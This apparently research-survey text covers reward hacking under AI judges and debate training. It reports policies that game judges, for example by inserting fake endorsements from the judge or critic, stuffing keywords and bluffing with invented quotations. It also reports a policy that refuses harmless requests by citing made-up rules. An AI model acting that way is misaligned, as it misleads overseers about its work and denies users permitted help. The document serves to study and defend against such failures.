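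These judges mostly learned to believe the agent, and their accuracy almost exactly matched the agent's. This resembles OpenTrust, the naive protocol that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used as a warning. But a judge that believed every claim would give the agent no incentive to be right. The trained judges lowered the agent's score when the cells exposed a false claim, which was enough to keep most of its claims honest.

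One scoring rule led to low judge accuracy but high agent accuracy. It required the opponent to name a class too, and the opponent often named the same one as the agent. Neither side then had an incentive to influence which cells the judge saw. Judges that couldn't see the claim were right only about 58% of the time on the digits, no better than with random cells, while the agents were right 89% to 94% of the time. A developer who had measured only judge accuracy would have rejected a protocol that produced mostly correct answers. The researchers suggest having the opponent name its class at the end, after all the cells are visible.

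In the image experiments, the opponent seems to help by keeping the agent away from the few unusual choices of cells that fool a frozen judge. Averaging over random cells protects the judge almost as well. Once the judge has learned how the agent chooses cells, there is less to protect against, and debate loses its advantage. This mechanism is simpler than the one in the theory of debate, where an opponent lets a limited judge settle questions that it couldn't settle otherwise. The Arcadia follow-up is consistent with the simpler mechanism, because averaging accounted for most of the benefit there too. If the same holds for language models, a developer might get much of what debate offers from a judge that reads many independent critiques.

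These results may not generalize to other tasks. Four random cells reveal a lot about a picture, but four random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot. Cells also can't contain false arguments. When the researchers let the players attach a one-bit message to each cell as a minimal form of argument, accuracy barely changed, because the players mostly used the message to repeat the agent's claim. Khan and colleagues found a much larger benefit from debate on QuALITY, where the judge knows almost nothing at the start.

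The frozen and trained judges also faced searches of different sizes. The strongest consultant against the frozen judge considered all 58,905 choices of cells, while the agents playing against the learning judges considered only 1,296 random ones. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the smaller search rather than from training the judge. The judges also learned from the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have for tasks that nobody can check. Updating a language-model judge during training raises the same problem.

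### Exploits that spread across questions

Best-of-N chooses an answer to each question separately, so nothing carries over from one question to the next. In reinforcement learning, all questions share the same weights, so rewarding a trick on one question makes the policy more likely to try it on the others. Arcadia Alignment lists this "universal judge-hacking" behaviour among the main things its method can't study. The keyword-stuffed preamble that an automatic optimizer once wrote to raise a judge's score is an example. Best-of-N could select such a preamble only if the model happened to write it, and the model would have to write it again for every question.

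Selection also limits how common any answer can become. Before training, roughly one in 9,200 answers from Lyu and colleagues' policy fell into the degenerate patterns that their judges sometimes accepted. Best-of-16 could raise that share to at most 0.17%, even if the judge always preferred those answers, and a sample of a few hundred answers would probably contain none. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. If every update doubled the share, ten updates would raise it to about 11%. But the policy has to find the pattern first, and Lyu and colleagues' policy didn't do so on its own.

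A protocol can therefore pass a selection test and still fail in training, which supports Arcadia Alignment's claim that passing is not sufficient. Its claim that passing is necessary is weaker, because selection can only choose among answers the model already writes, while training can teach a debater something new. On one of the programming problems, even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample, and stronger selection among the critiques made the chosen solutions less accurate. A critic trained on thousands of such problems might have learned to find a counterexample, so debate could fail under selection and still work in training.

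## Reinforcement learning against a fixed AI judge

In 2026 several researchers went beyond selection and trained policies against a fixed judge on problems with known answers. Most used much the same design.

1. They choose problems whose answers a program can check, usually school mathematics.
2. The policy writes several answers to each problem. A judge reads them without the answer key, and its verdicts are the only reward.
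3. The key stays hidden from both models. The researchers use it to measure policy accuracy on problems held out of training, and compare this with the share of answers that the judge accepts.
4. In a control run, they let the key supply the reward and keep everything else the same.

If acceptance rises and accuracy doesn't, the policy has learned to convince the judge. The control shows whether it could have learned anything better.

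### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on its own verdicts, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each training question, the model wrote four answers and scored them. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes an answer the judge accepted more probable relative to one it rejected. On the 1,319 test problems, the pass rate rose to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate held at about 90% and accuracy still didn't change.

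Since the same model was both policy and judge, the judge might have become more lenient during training. Zhou checked this by having a frozen copy of the original model judge the policy's wrong answers on 128 of the problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the policy's mistakes had become more convincing. The accepted answers from after training were tidily laid out but contained arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than the earlier ones.

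Judges that had no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers afterwards. In the panel of three model families, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma-3-12B. For a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, it rose from 57% to 77%. When Zhou rewarded the policy only if three judges from different families all accepted an answer, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. The policy had learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and accuracy did not change.

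In the control run, which rewarded correct answers, the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than a point, so the growing gap under the AI judge came from the judge's rewards and not from DPO. But accuracy rose by only three points in the control, even though the policy was wrong most of the time. A perfect judge could hardly have raised it more in so short a run, so the flat accuracy under the AI judge is weak evidence that AI judges can't make a policy more accurate. The evidence that training made wrong answers more convincing is much stronger.

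The outcome also depends on chance. Zhou ran the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and hardly moved or fell in the other two.

### How much the suppressed reasoning matters

To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the policy return only a final answer and a short trace. The same model gets about 84% of similar problems right when it can reason at length. When Zhou trained it with reasoning allowed, the final gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about nine points. There was no hacking on a set of factual questions where the model was already 89% accurate.

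After the policy trained with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Only 16% of the answers were wrong, so the gap was small, at about nine points (54% of 16%). Suppressing the policy's reasoning therefore exaggerates how much it can gain by being persuasive, but the judge accepts many wrong answers either way. This result comes from a single run.

The main experiment made accuracy low artificially, but low accuracy also occurs naturally on hard tasks. A 1.7-billion-parameter model, free to reason, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and as its own judge it accepted 45% of its wrong programs. When Zhou applied best-of-N, choosing the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap widened from 20 to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Best-of-N involves no training, though.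 Zhou reports no training run on a task that the policy found hard while it could reason, so the rest of the evidence for that case has to come from other experiments.

### A judge that must answer first

Telling the judge to be careful did not help much. Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer when it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge commit to its own answer first, a protection that follows from the theory. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the same change brought the rate to 3.5%.

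A judge that reads a worked solution first tends to go along with it, which Zhou calls anchoring. A judge that solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer can't be anchored, and it did about as well, accepting 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones. When Zhou used this judge's verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs.

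In the programming experiment, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly worse when it had to commit to a solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The gap under best-of-16 rose from 59 to 64 points. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

The main experiment is close to the best possible case, because the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy, the same model with its reasoning switched off, solved about 20%. In scalable oversight, the policy is more capable than the judge. When only the policy can answer a question, its right answer doesn't match the judge's wrong one, so it gets no reward. Such a judge is hard to fool, but training against it can at best teach the policy to agree with the judge.

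The evidence for having the judge solve the problem first has two more limits. In the repeat with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on, so some of the improvement may come from extra thinking. The policy's accuracy also stayed flat even with this near-perfect reward, so the remedy prevented hacking, but the experiment doesn't show that it produces a better policy. Zhou leaves essays and advice to future work, and suggests that a judge might commit to a marking scheme or to a test it can run.

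### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang's policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, wrote out full solutions. After brief training on worked examples, they solved 33% and 61% of held-out GSM8K problems. Wang then trained them with GRPO against eight frozen judges from four model families, in twelve policy-judge pairs with two to four runs each. The judge was given the problem and the solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more likely the judge was to answer "yes" than "no".

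The table gives a selection of the results on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Policy | Policy accuracy | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
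| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Answer key (control) | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | not applicable |
| Answer key (control) | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | not applicable |

The largest average gain in any pair was just under 0.04, about one standard error on 200 problems. Training against the strongest judge did not reduce accuracy. With the weakest judges, accuracy collapsed, but a developer watching only the judge's score would have seen a nearly perfect one.

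Even the control, training against the answer key, raised the larger policy's accuracy by only 0.054 and the smaller one's by no detectable amount, so an ideal judge could have added about five percentage points at most. These runs can show that a bad judge severely harms a policy, but they can hardly distinguish a judge that doesn't improve the policy from one that improves it slightly.

Accuracy during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 24% to 39%. These figures come from randomly sampled answers, and Wang compared them with the policy's most probable answer to each question. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, sampled accuracy had risen by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one, but accuracy on the most probable answers had risen by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The policies had mostly become more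 consistent, more often giving the answers they already favoured. This also happened early in the control runs, so it isn't a sign of hacking, but a researcher could easily mistake it for learning.

The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31. An AI agent classified 220 such answers and found that 127 had the wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 had a misread number. The policy didn't need to discover an unusual way to fool the judges, because they accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training and so rewarded mistakes from the first step.

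Training against a judge can also help before it does harm. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward comes from an evaluator model's answers to questions about each solution, such as whether it is correct. Accuracy rose strongly at first, then levelled off. When the researchers kept training far past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues also saw a rise and then a decline in their baseline for debate, a run without a critic. Stopping at the peak avoids the collapse, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers.

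### Does the judge or the gap set the pace?

Wang tried to settle a disagreement about why some judges fail sooner than others. What Wang calls the gap account attributes this to the difference in capability between the judge and the policy, while the judge account attributes it to the judge's own quality. Kenton and colleagues take the first view in their 2026 paper on debate training, writing that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), model the success of oversight as a function of the capability gap, which, according to Wang, they measure in Elo ratings for the task.

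The accounts make different predictions only if a researcher varies the judge and the policy separately. Wang measures the judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. With $a$ for policy accuracy, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead. To measure how badly training has fooled a judge, Wang uses the share of its initial resistance that it has lost,

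$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0},$$

where $f_0$ is its false-positive rate at the start and $f$ the current one. A judge that began by accepting 26.5% of wrong answers reaches $h = 0.5$ when it accepts about 63%.

Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance went against the gap account. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the small policy (a gap of 2.40) than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger policy (1.49), so it should have lasted at least as long. But it reached $h = 0.5$ after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. It was also fooled more by the end, with $h$ at 0.82 against 0.41. In the second comparison, the judge with the larger lead lasted about 19 steps, compared with 37 for the one with the smaller lead.

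Across all twelve pairs, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Wang doesn't treat this as conclusive, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. For speed, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero, and the case rests on the two comparisons. Because there were only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC on a logarithmic scale minus one of two constants, and twelve pairs can't do much to separate the gap from AUC.

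The dispute is narrower than it first appears, because Kenton and colleagues made their claim about judges weaker than the policy, and in eleven of Wang's pairs the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the remaining pair, the judge had 0.6 billion parameters but was hardly weaker than the policy, solving 58.5% of the problems against the policy's 61%. It was fooled about as completely as the judge Wang compared it with, but both were fooled at rates so close to the maximum that the comparison could hardly have shown a difference.

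The evidence from Kenton and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. They weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fifty words, and the policy hacked it faster. Both accounts predict this result, because weakening the judge while keeping the policy the same also changed the gap between them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* varied the sizes of both the policy and the reward model on creative writing. It found that the reward model's size mattered most, even when the reward model was much larger than the policy, which favours the judge account.

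However, a judge's AUC also depends on the policy whose answers it judges. Wang tested four judges on both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge's AUC was 0.740 on the small policy's answers and 0.677 on the larger one's. A better policy seems to make mistakes that are harder to spot, so AUC, used as a measure of the judge's own quality, already includes part of the gap.

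Developers who use the previous model to judge the next need to know whether a judge's own quality or its gap over the policy determines how long it holds out. If quality does, each generation of judges should hold out longer on the same kind of task. If the gap does, later judges won't hold out longer, because the policy improves as fast as the judge. Size alone isn't a reliable guide in either case. Among Wang's judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training the same small policy against each judge left $h$ at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. These models are tiny by current standards, and all of them gave one-word verdicts on one set of school problems. Larger judges that reason may behave differently.

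### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tests judges that reason. The tasks are general requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. Like Gao and colleagues in 2022, Liu and colleagues used a strong model as the gold standard. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. The others learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further to score accurately.

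They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each kind of judge, for up to 1,200 steps. Almost every policy eventually got close to the top score from the judge it trained against, but scores from the gold judge rose for some policies and fell for others. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test alongside the training results.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Policy's score from the gold judge |
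|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a marking scheme | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning not copied | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning not copied | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

A developer who chose the judge with the best score on the fixed test would have picked one that the policies later hacked. The two 4-billion-parameter judges scored less than a point apart on that test, but training policies against them had opposite outcomes. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking and let the policies reach a higher peak first, but didn't prevent it.

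The gold judge's scores for policies trained against the reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, but the policies' answers show that these gains were misleading. Liu and colleagues read over 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that it was declining harmless requests, justifying each refusal with a made-up rule and assuring the reader that the refusal was correct. The gold judge scored these answers highly even though its instructions already warned against manipulation, and it continued to do so after the researchers rewrote the warnings several times to target this pattern.

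The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat the reference model about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Gemini 2.5, a far larger model. A second policy, trained against a judge that compares two answers, did as well on creative writing and also scored 86% on the benchmark's hard questions. The policies built on the two other models didn't reach this level, so the result may depend on the starting model.

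Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are much more effective for training, provided that the judges learn from the gold judge's reasoning and reason at length. Their evidence also allows a less favourable reading. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so a policy trained on the copy learns tricks that also work on the original. On this reading, the other judges' failures were visible only because those judges had different weaknesses, so the gold judge could still detect the hacking. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every measurement comes from an AI judge.

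This weakens all results that rely on a stronger model as the standard. The gold judge in these experiments was a one-off test that scored the policies but never supplied a reward. Training against its students was still enough to defeat it. Similarly, training against one judge made Zhou's policy more convincing to judges from other families.

### Predicting hacking before training

Zhou's risk score is the simplest attempt to predict, before an expensive training run, whether a judge will stay reliable. It multiplies the judge's initial false-positive rate by the policy's error rate. The score ranked the settings correctly across answer formats and model families. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, used as its own judge, initially accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, and the gap it developed was smaller, as expected from the score.

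Wang compared the risk score with ten other quantities that a developer can measure before training, using the eight pairs whose outcomes were already known. The risk score's rank correlation with how deeply the judge was fooled was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for plain AUC. The best candidate, at 0.95, was a slope that describes how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's score. With many candidates and only eight data points, the slope may have ranked first by luck. Wang therefore fixed its predictions in advance, recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, and trained the small policy against three judges that had not been used to choose the slope.

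The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three. The slope's error in predicting how deeply each judge would be fooled was also about twice as large as AUC's. Wang calls the test inconclusive, which is fair, because random guessing would order three judges correctly one time in six. The test is still useful, because the screening result of 0.95 would have looked impressive without it.

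These predictors don't distinguish between kinds of mistakes the judge makes. Lyu and colleagues instead ask which weakness a policy will exploit first. Their judges, unlike Zhou's and Wang's, could see the reference answer and made few errors on ordinary answers, but they accepted some degenerate ones. A policy can learn to give a degenerate answer only if it happens to produce one and the judge then rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the starting policy produces each kind of degenerate answer by how often the judge accepts it, and call the result *exposure*.

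In a training step with 256 answers, a trick that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards. A trick that appears in only 0.5% of them but gets past the judge 90% of the time earns about one. The policy should therefore learn the more common trick first, even though the other would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

In each of the 12 main runs in which the policy exploited a pattern, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted the first pattern in 6 of these runs, and the policy's own habits alone predicted it in 2. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. The predictions were correct in all six runs with two competing planted patterns, and in three of the four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern.

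Ordinary accuracy separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly worse than chance, partly because it is a single number for each judge and can't rank patterns within a run. One comparison between judges avoids this limitation, and in it the more accurate judge was hacked more often. A judge that was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers was hacked in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, was hacked in one.

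Wang found that the judge's AUC predicted the damage fairly well, which is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' result. Wang's judges made common errors, which show up in any sample of ordinary answers, so a one-off test detects them. The errors that mattered in Lyu and colleagues' study were rare ones that such a test misses.

Problem difficulty also mattered. Lyu and colleagues saw hacking only on problems that the starting policy solved once or twice in eight tries, and never on those it usually solved. This happens because, on a hard problem, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the weight it would get on an easy problem. This agrees with Zhou's finding that policies with low accuracy are the ones at risk, and it is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard problems.

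Exposure predicts which pattern comes first, but in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later. It also works only for patterns that somebody has thought to list and test.

The rest of the training recipe affects when hacking begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on coding tasks where automated tests supply the reward and the policy can cheat them. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which half of the answers cheat. A policy that cheated more at the start didn't necessarily reach that point sooner, and the same starting policy reached it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the number of answers per question and the order of the problems. Putting easy problems before hard ones made the onset earlier.

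Deng and colleagues fit a simulator to ten runs of a small model (0.6 billion parameters) and used it to forecast when hacking would begin in runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. For eight new training recipes, its median forecast was off by 11%. Estimates from five actual runs of the larger model were off by 24%, because repeated runs vary so much. Using the simulator to choose the order of the problems let them train almost twice as long before hacking took over. The simulator has to learn from runs in which a program can identify cheating. A program can detect tampering with a test, but when the judge is a language model and the cheating is a fluent wrong answer, it needs the answer key.

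## Reinforcement learning with two debaters

The policies in the previous section only had to convince a judge. Debate training adds an opponent, which is rewarded when the judge rejects the policy's answer. Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that honesty would be the best strategy at the equilibrium of such a game, but real models start far from any equilibrium. Guan and Hou's small models barely learned, so their runs provide little evidence about what a capable opponent would do. Work with stronger models began earlier, with debates about stories the judge couldn't read.

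### Debates over hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a version of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model wrote an argument for each. The judge saw both arguments, with a mark on every quotation that matched the passage. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier Anthropic debate experiments had failed to engage with their opponents.

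The reward came from the judge's *logits*, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next words. If the judge scored answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5, the argument for A got a reward of 1.5 and the argument for B got −1.5.

The debaters became more persuasive during training, and their Elo ratings rose. But the judge was not clearly more accurate with strong debaters than with weak ones. Its accuracy rose only when Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to the training questions. After 50 steps it was right on 77.7% of 500 new questions, up from 73.1%. A judge trained on the same answers without any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned something about reading debates. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak for a link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy to appear.

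Arnesen and colleagues found such a link a year later. They used the hard questions from QuALITY, with one debater defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote opening speeches at the same time, then each wrote a second speech after reading the other's first. Both were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, first trained on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.

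Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments and used it as the judge. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues' judge had the same weakness, so it was unclear whether the problem was consultancy itself or only a gullible judge. The fine-tuned judge was more sceptical and better calibrated, and it stayed frozen while the debaters trained.

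For training, they modified direct preference optimization, the method that Zhou later used. The standard version records only which of two texts the judge preferred. Theirs also uses the size of the difference. If $r(y)$ is the judge's average confidence in a debater's side after speech $y$, the model learns to prefer speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ with probability

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\,(r(y_0) - r(y_1))}},$$

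with $\gamma = 7$ for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is 80%. If the figures are 51% and 50%, the target is 52%, so the model learns almost nothing from a difference that is probably noise.

To get the comparisons, they wrote two versions of a debater's opening speech, continued the debate from each, and wrote two versions of the second speech in each continuation. This gives four endings and three comparisons. The reward for an opening speech is the judge's average confidence over the two endings that follow it.

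Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 questions. A consultant trained the same way convinced the judge in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted the story about twice as much as before. The consultants quoted it less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech was repeated from their first. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they hadn't trained with, an untrained GPT-4o. Its ranking of the debaters had a 0.98 correlation with the trained judge's. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of one judge.

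Arnesen and colleagues also measured how much having an opponent helped the judge. The judge's accuracy averaged 68% with a single consultant and 77% with debate. It was 75% when the judge read two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. Single-round debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, helped the judge about as much as two-round debates.

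This result is still about the judge, because Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, as Radhakrishnan had, which left no policy accuracy to measure. Their debaters were also much weaker models than their judge, whose only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues let the policy choose its own answer. One player, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticizes the solution.

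1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words applies to the critique, depending on the run, and he loses reward in proportion to any excess.
3. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
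4. Alice earns the share $r$ of verdicts in her favour, and Bob earns $1-r$.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters, Alice and Bob, with different prompts and learns from both roles. To train a turn, the researchers run the debate once up to that point, sample several versions of the turn, and finish the debate from each version. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch trains the model as Alice and half as Bob.

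The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. This policy had room to learn mathematics as well as persuasion, whereas the policies that Zhou and Wang trained gained only a few points even when the answer key supplied the reward.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same policy. In the baseline, the judge scores Alice's solution and there is no Bob. In the other, the reward comes from the answer key, which gives an approximate ceiling.

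| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed part of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling. With one more decimal place, the share is the same measure that Burns and colleagues used for weak supervision:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

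The difference after the peak matters more. Without an opponent, accuracy fell while the judge's scores kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy peaked later and stayed there. A developer with an answer key could stop the baseline at its best point and would lose only two percentage points by not using debate. Without a key, the developer sees only the rising reward and can't tell when to stop. A method that holds its peak accuracy gives a good policy even if training runs past that point.

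### How solid the result is

The 45% figure is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run, with a 95% interval that starts at 75.9%. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. If the interval is roughly symmetrical, a ceiling at its upper end would mean debate closed only about a third. Kenton and colleagues also note that their statistics treat several answers to the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point gain look more certain than it is.

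The way they measured the peak may slightly favour debate. They found each run's best stretch on the validation problems and reported accuracy on that same stretch. A run that stays near its peak longer has more chances to score high by luck.

The debate runs also put less optimization pressure on Alice. For stability, they used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained Alice. Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change when hacking begins, so gentler training may partly explain why debate's gains lasted longer. It wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak or the change in what Alice wrote. A longer baseline run at the lower rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

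To track hacking, Kenton and colleagues use the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when the verdicts are always right and 0 when they are unrelated to correctness. In terms of policy accuracy $a$, the acceptance rate $p$, and the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, $t$ and $f$, it comes to

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

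They count a falling MCC as reward hacking. Because of the square root in its formula, MCC can also fall slightly when the policy improves. For a judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, it drops from 0.79 to 0.76 as policy accuracy rises from 65% to 75%. This effect can't explain the baseline's late decline, because accuracy was falling too. Under debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer.

### What the players learned

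When Alice trained without an opponent, her solutions began to include comments written as if by the judge, or by a Bob who had found no mistakes. About 90% of her solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of the published examples is a puzzle about nine numbered letters. During the day, a boss puts them one at a time on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters.

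Alice reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or already typed, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities. She assumed letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or may type it after some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704. Alice then added invented reactions in which Bob agreed with every step and the judge found the argument easy to follow. The real judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer.

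With Bob in the game, Alice stopped doing this, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, but this seldom worked. In one late example, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression and used a limiting case that no real numbers satisfy. In under 100 words, Bob showed that the equation for that case had only one real root when it needed three positive ones, and the judge rejected the answer.

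Bob conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. In the standard prompt, the researchers told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. In another version, they told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Both prompts led to the same behaviour because he received a reward only when the judge ruled against her.

The theory of debate leaves open whether two learning players will converge or keep cycling through strategies. Kenton and colleagues tested this by pitting each version of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. The versions in each match were only about 5% of the run apart, so the test might miss slower cycles. It also doesn't show that Bob was close to the best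 possible critic. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one side while the other trains further against it, which would be a stronger test of how close Bob was.

When the answer key supplied the reward, the policy scored much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when a judge supplied the reward, and cutting the training set to a fifth of its size made this difference larger. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on all of them, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a few hackable training questions could teach a policy to exploit the judge on every question.

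### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

A judge that can't solve the problems itself has to depend more on the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore took the weakened judge, which gave a short verdict without reasoning first, and added a third turn in which Alice answers Bob's critique. The judge was most robust with all three turns, less so with only Bob's critique, and least so with no opponent. Policy accuracy followed the same order. Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced a policy almost as accurate as training against the normal judge without one. Preliminary runs with the normal judge found no benefit from the extra turn.

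The debates were poor. With the weakened judge, Bob bluffed by making up quotations, claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and putting his accusations in bold or capital letters. In the three-turn version, Alice replied in the same style, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when she had the last word than when Bob did. So the extra turn offset Bob's exaggeration, but the debates weren't quite the careful exchange of arguments that the theory describes.

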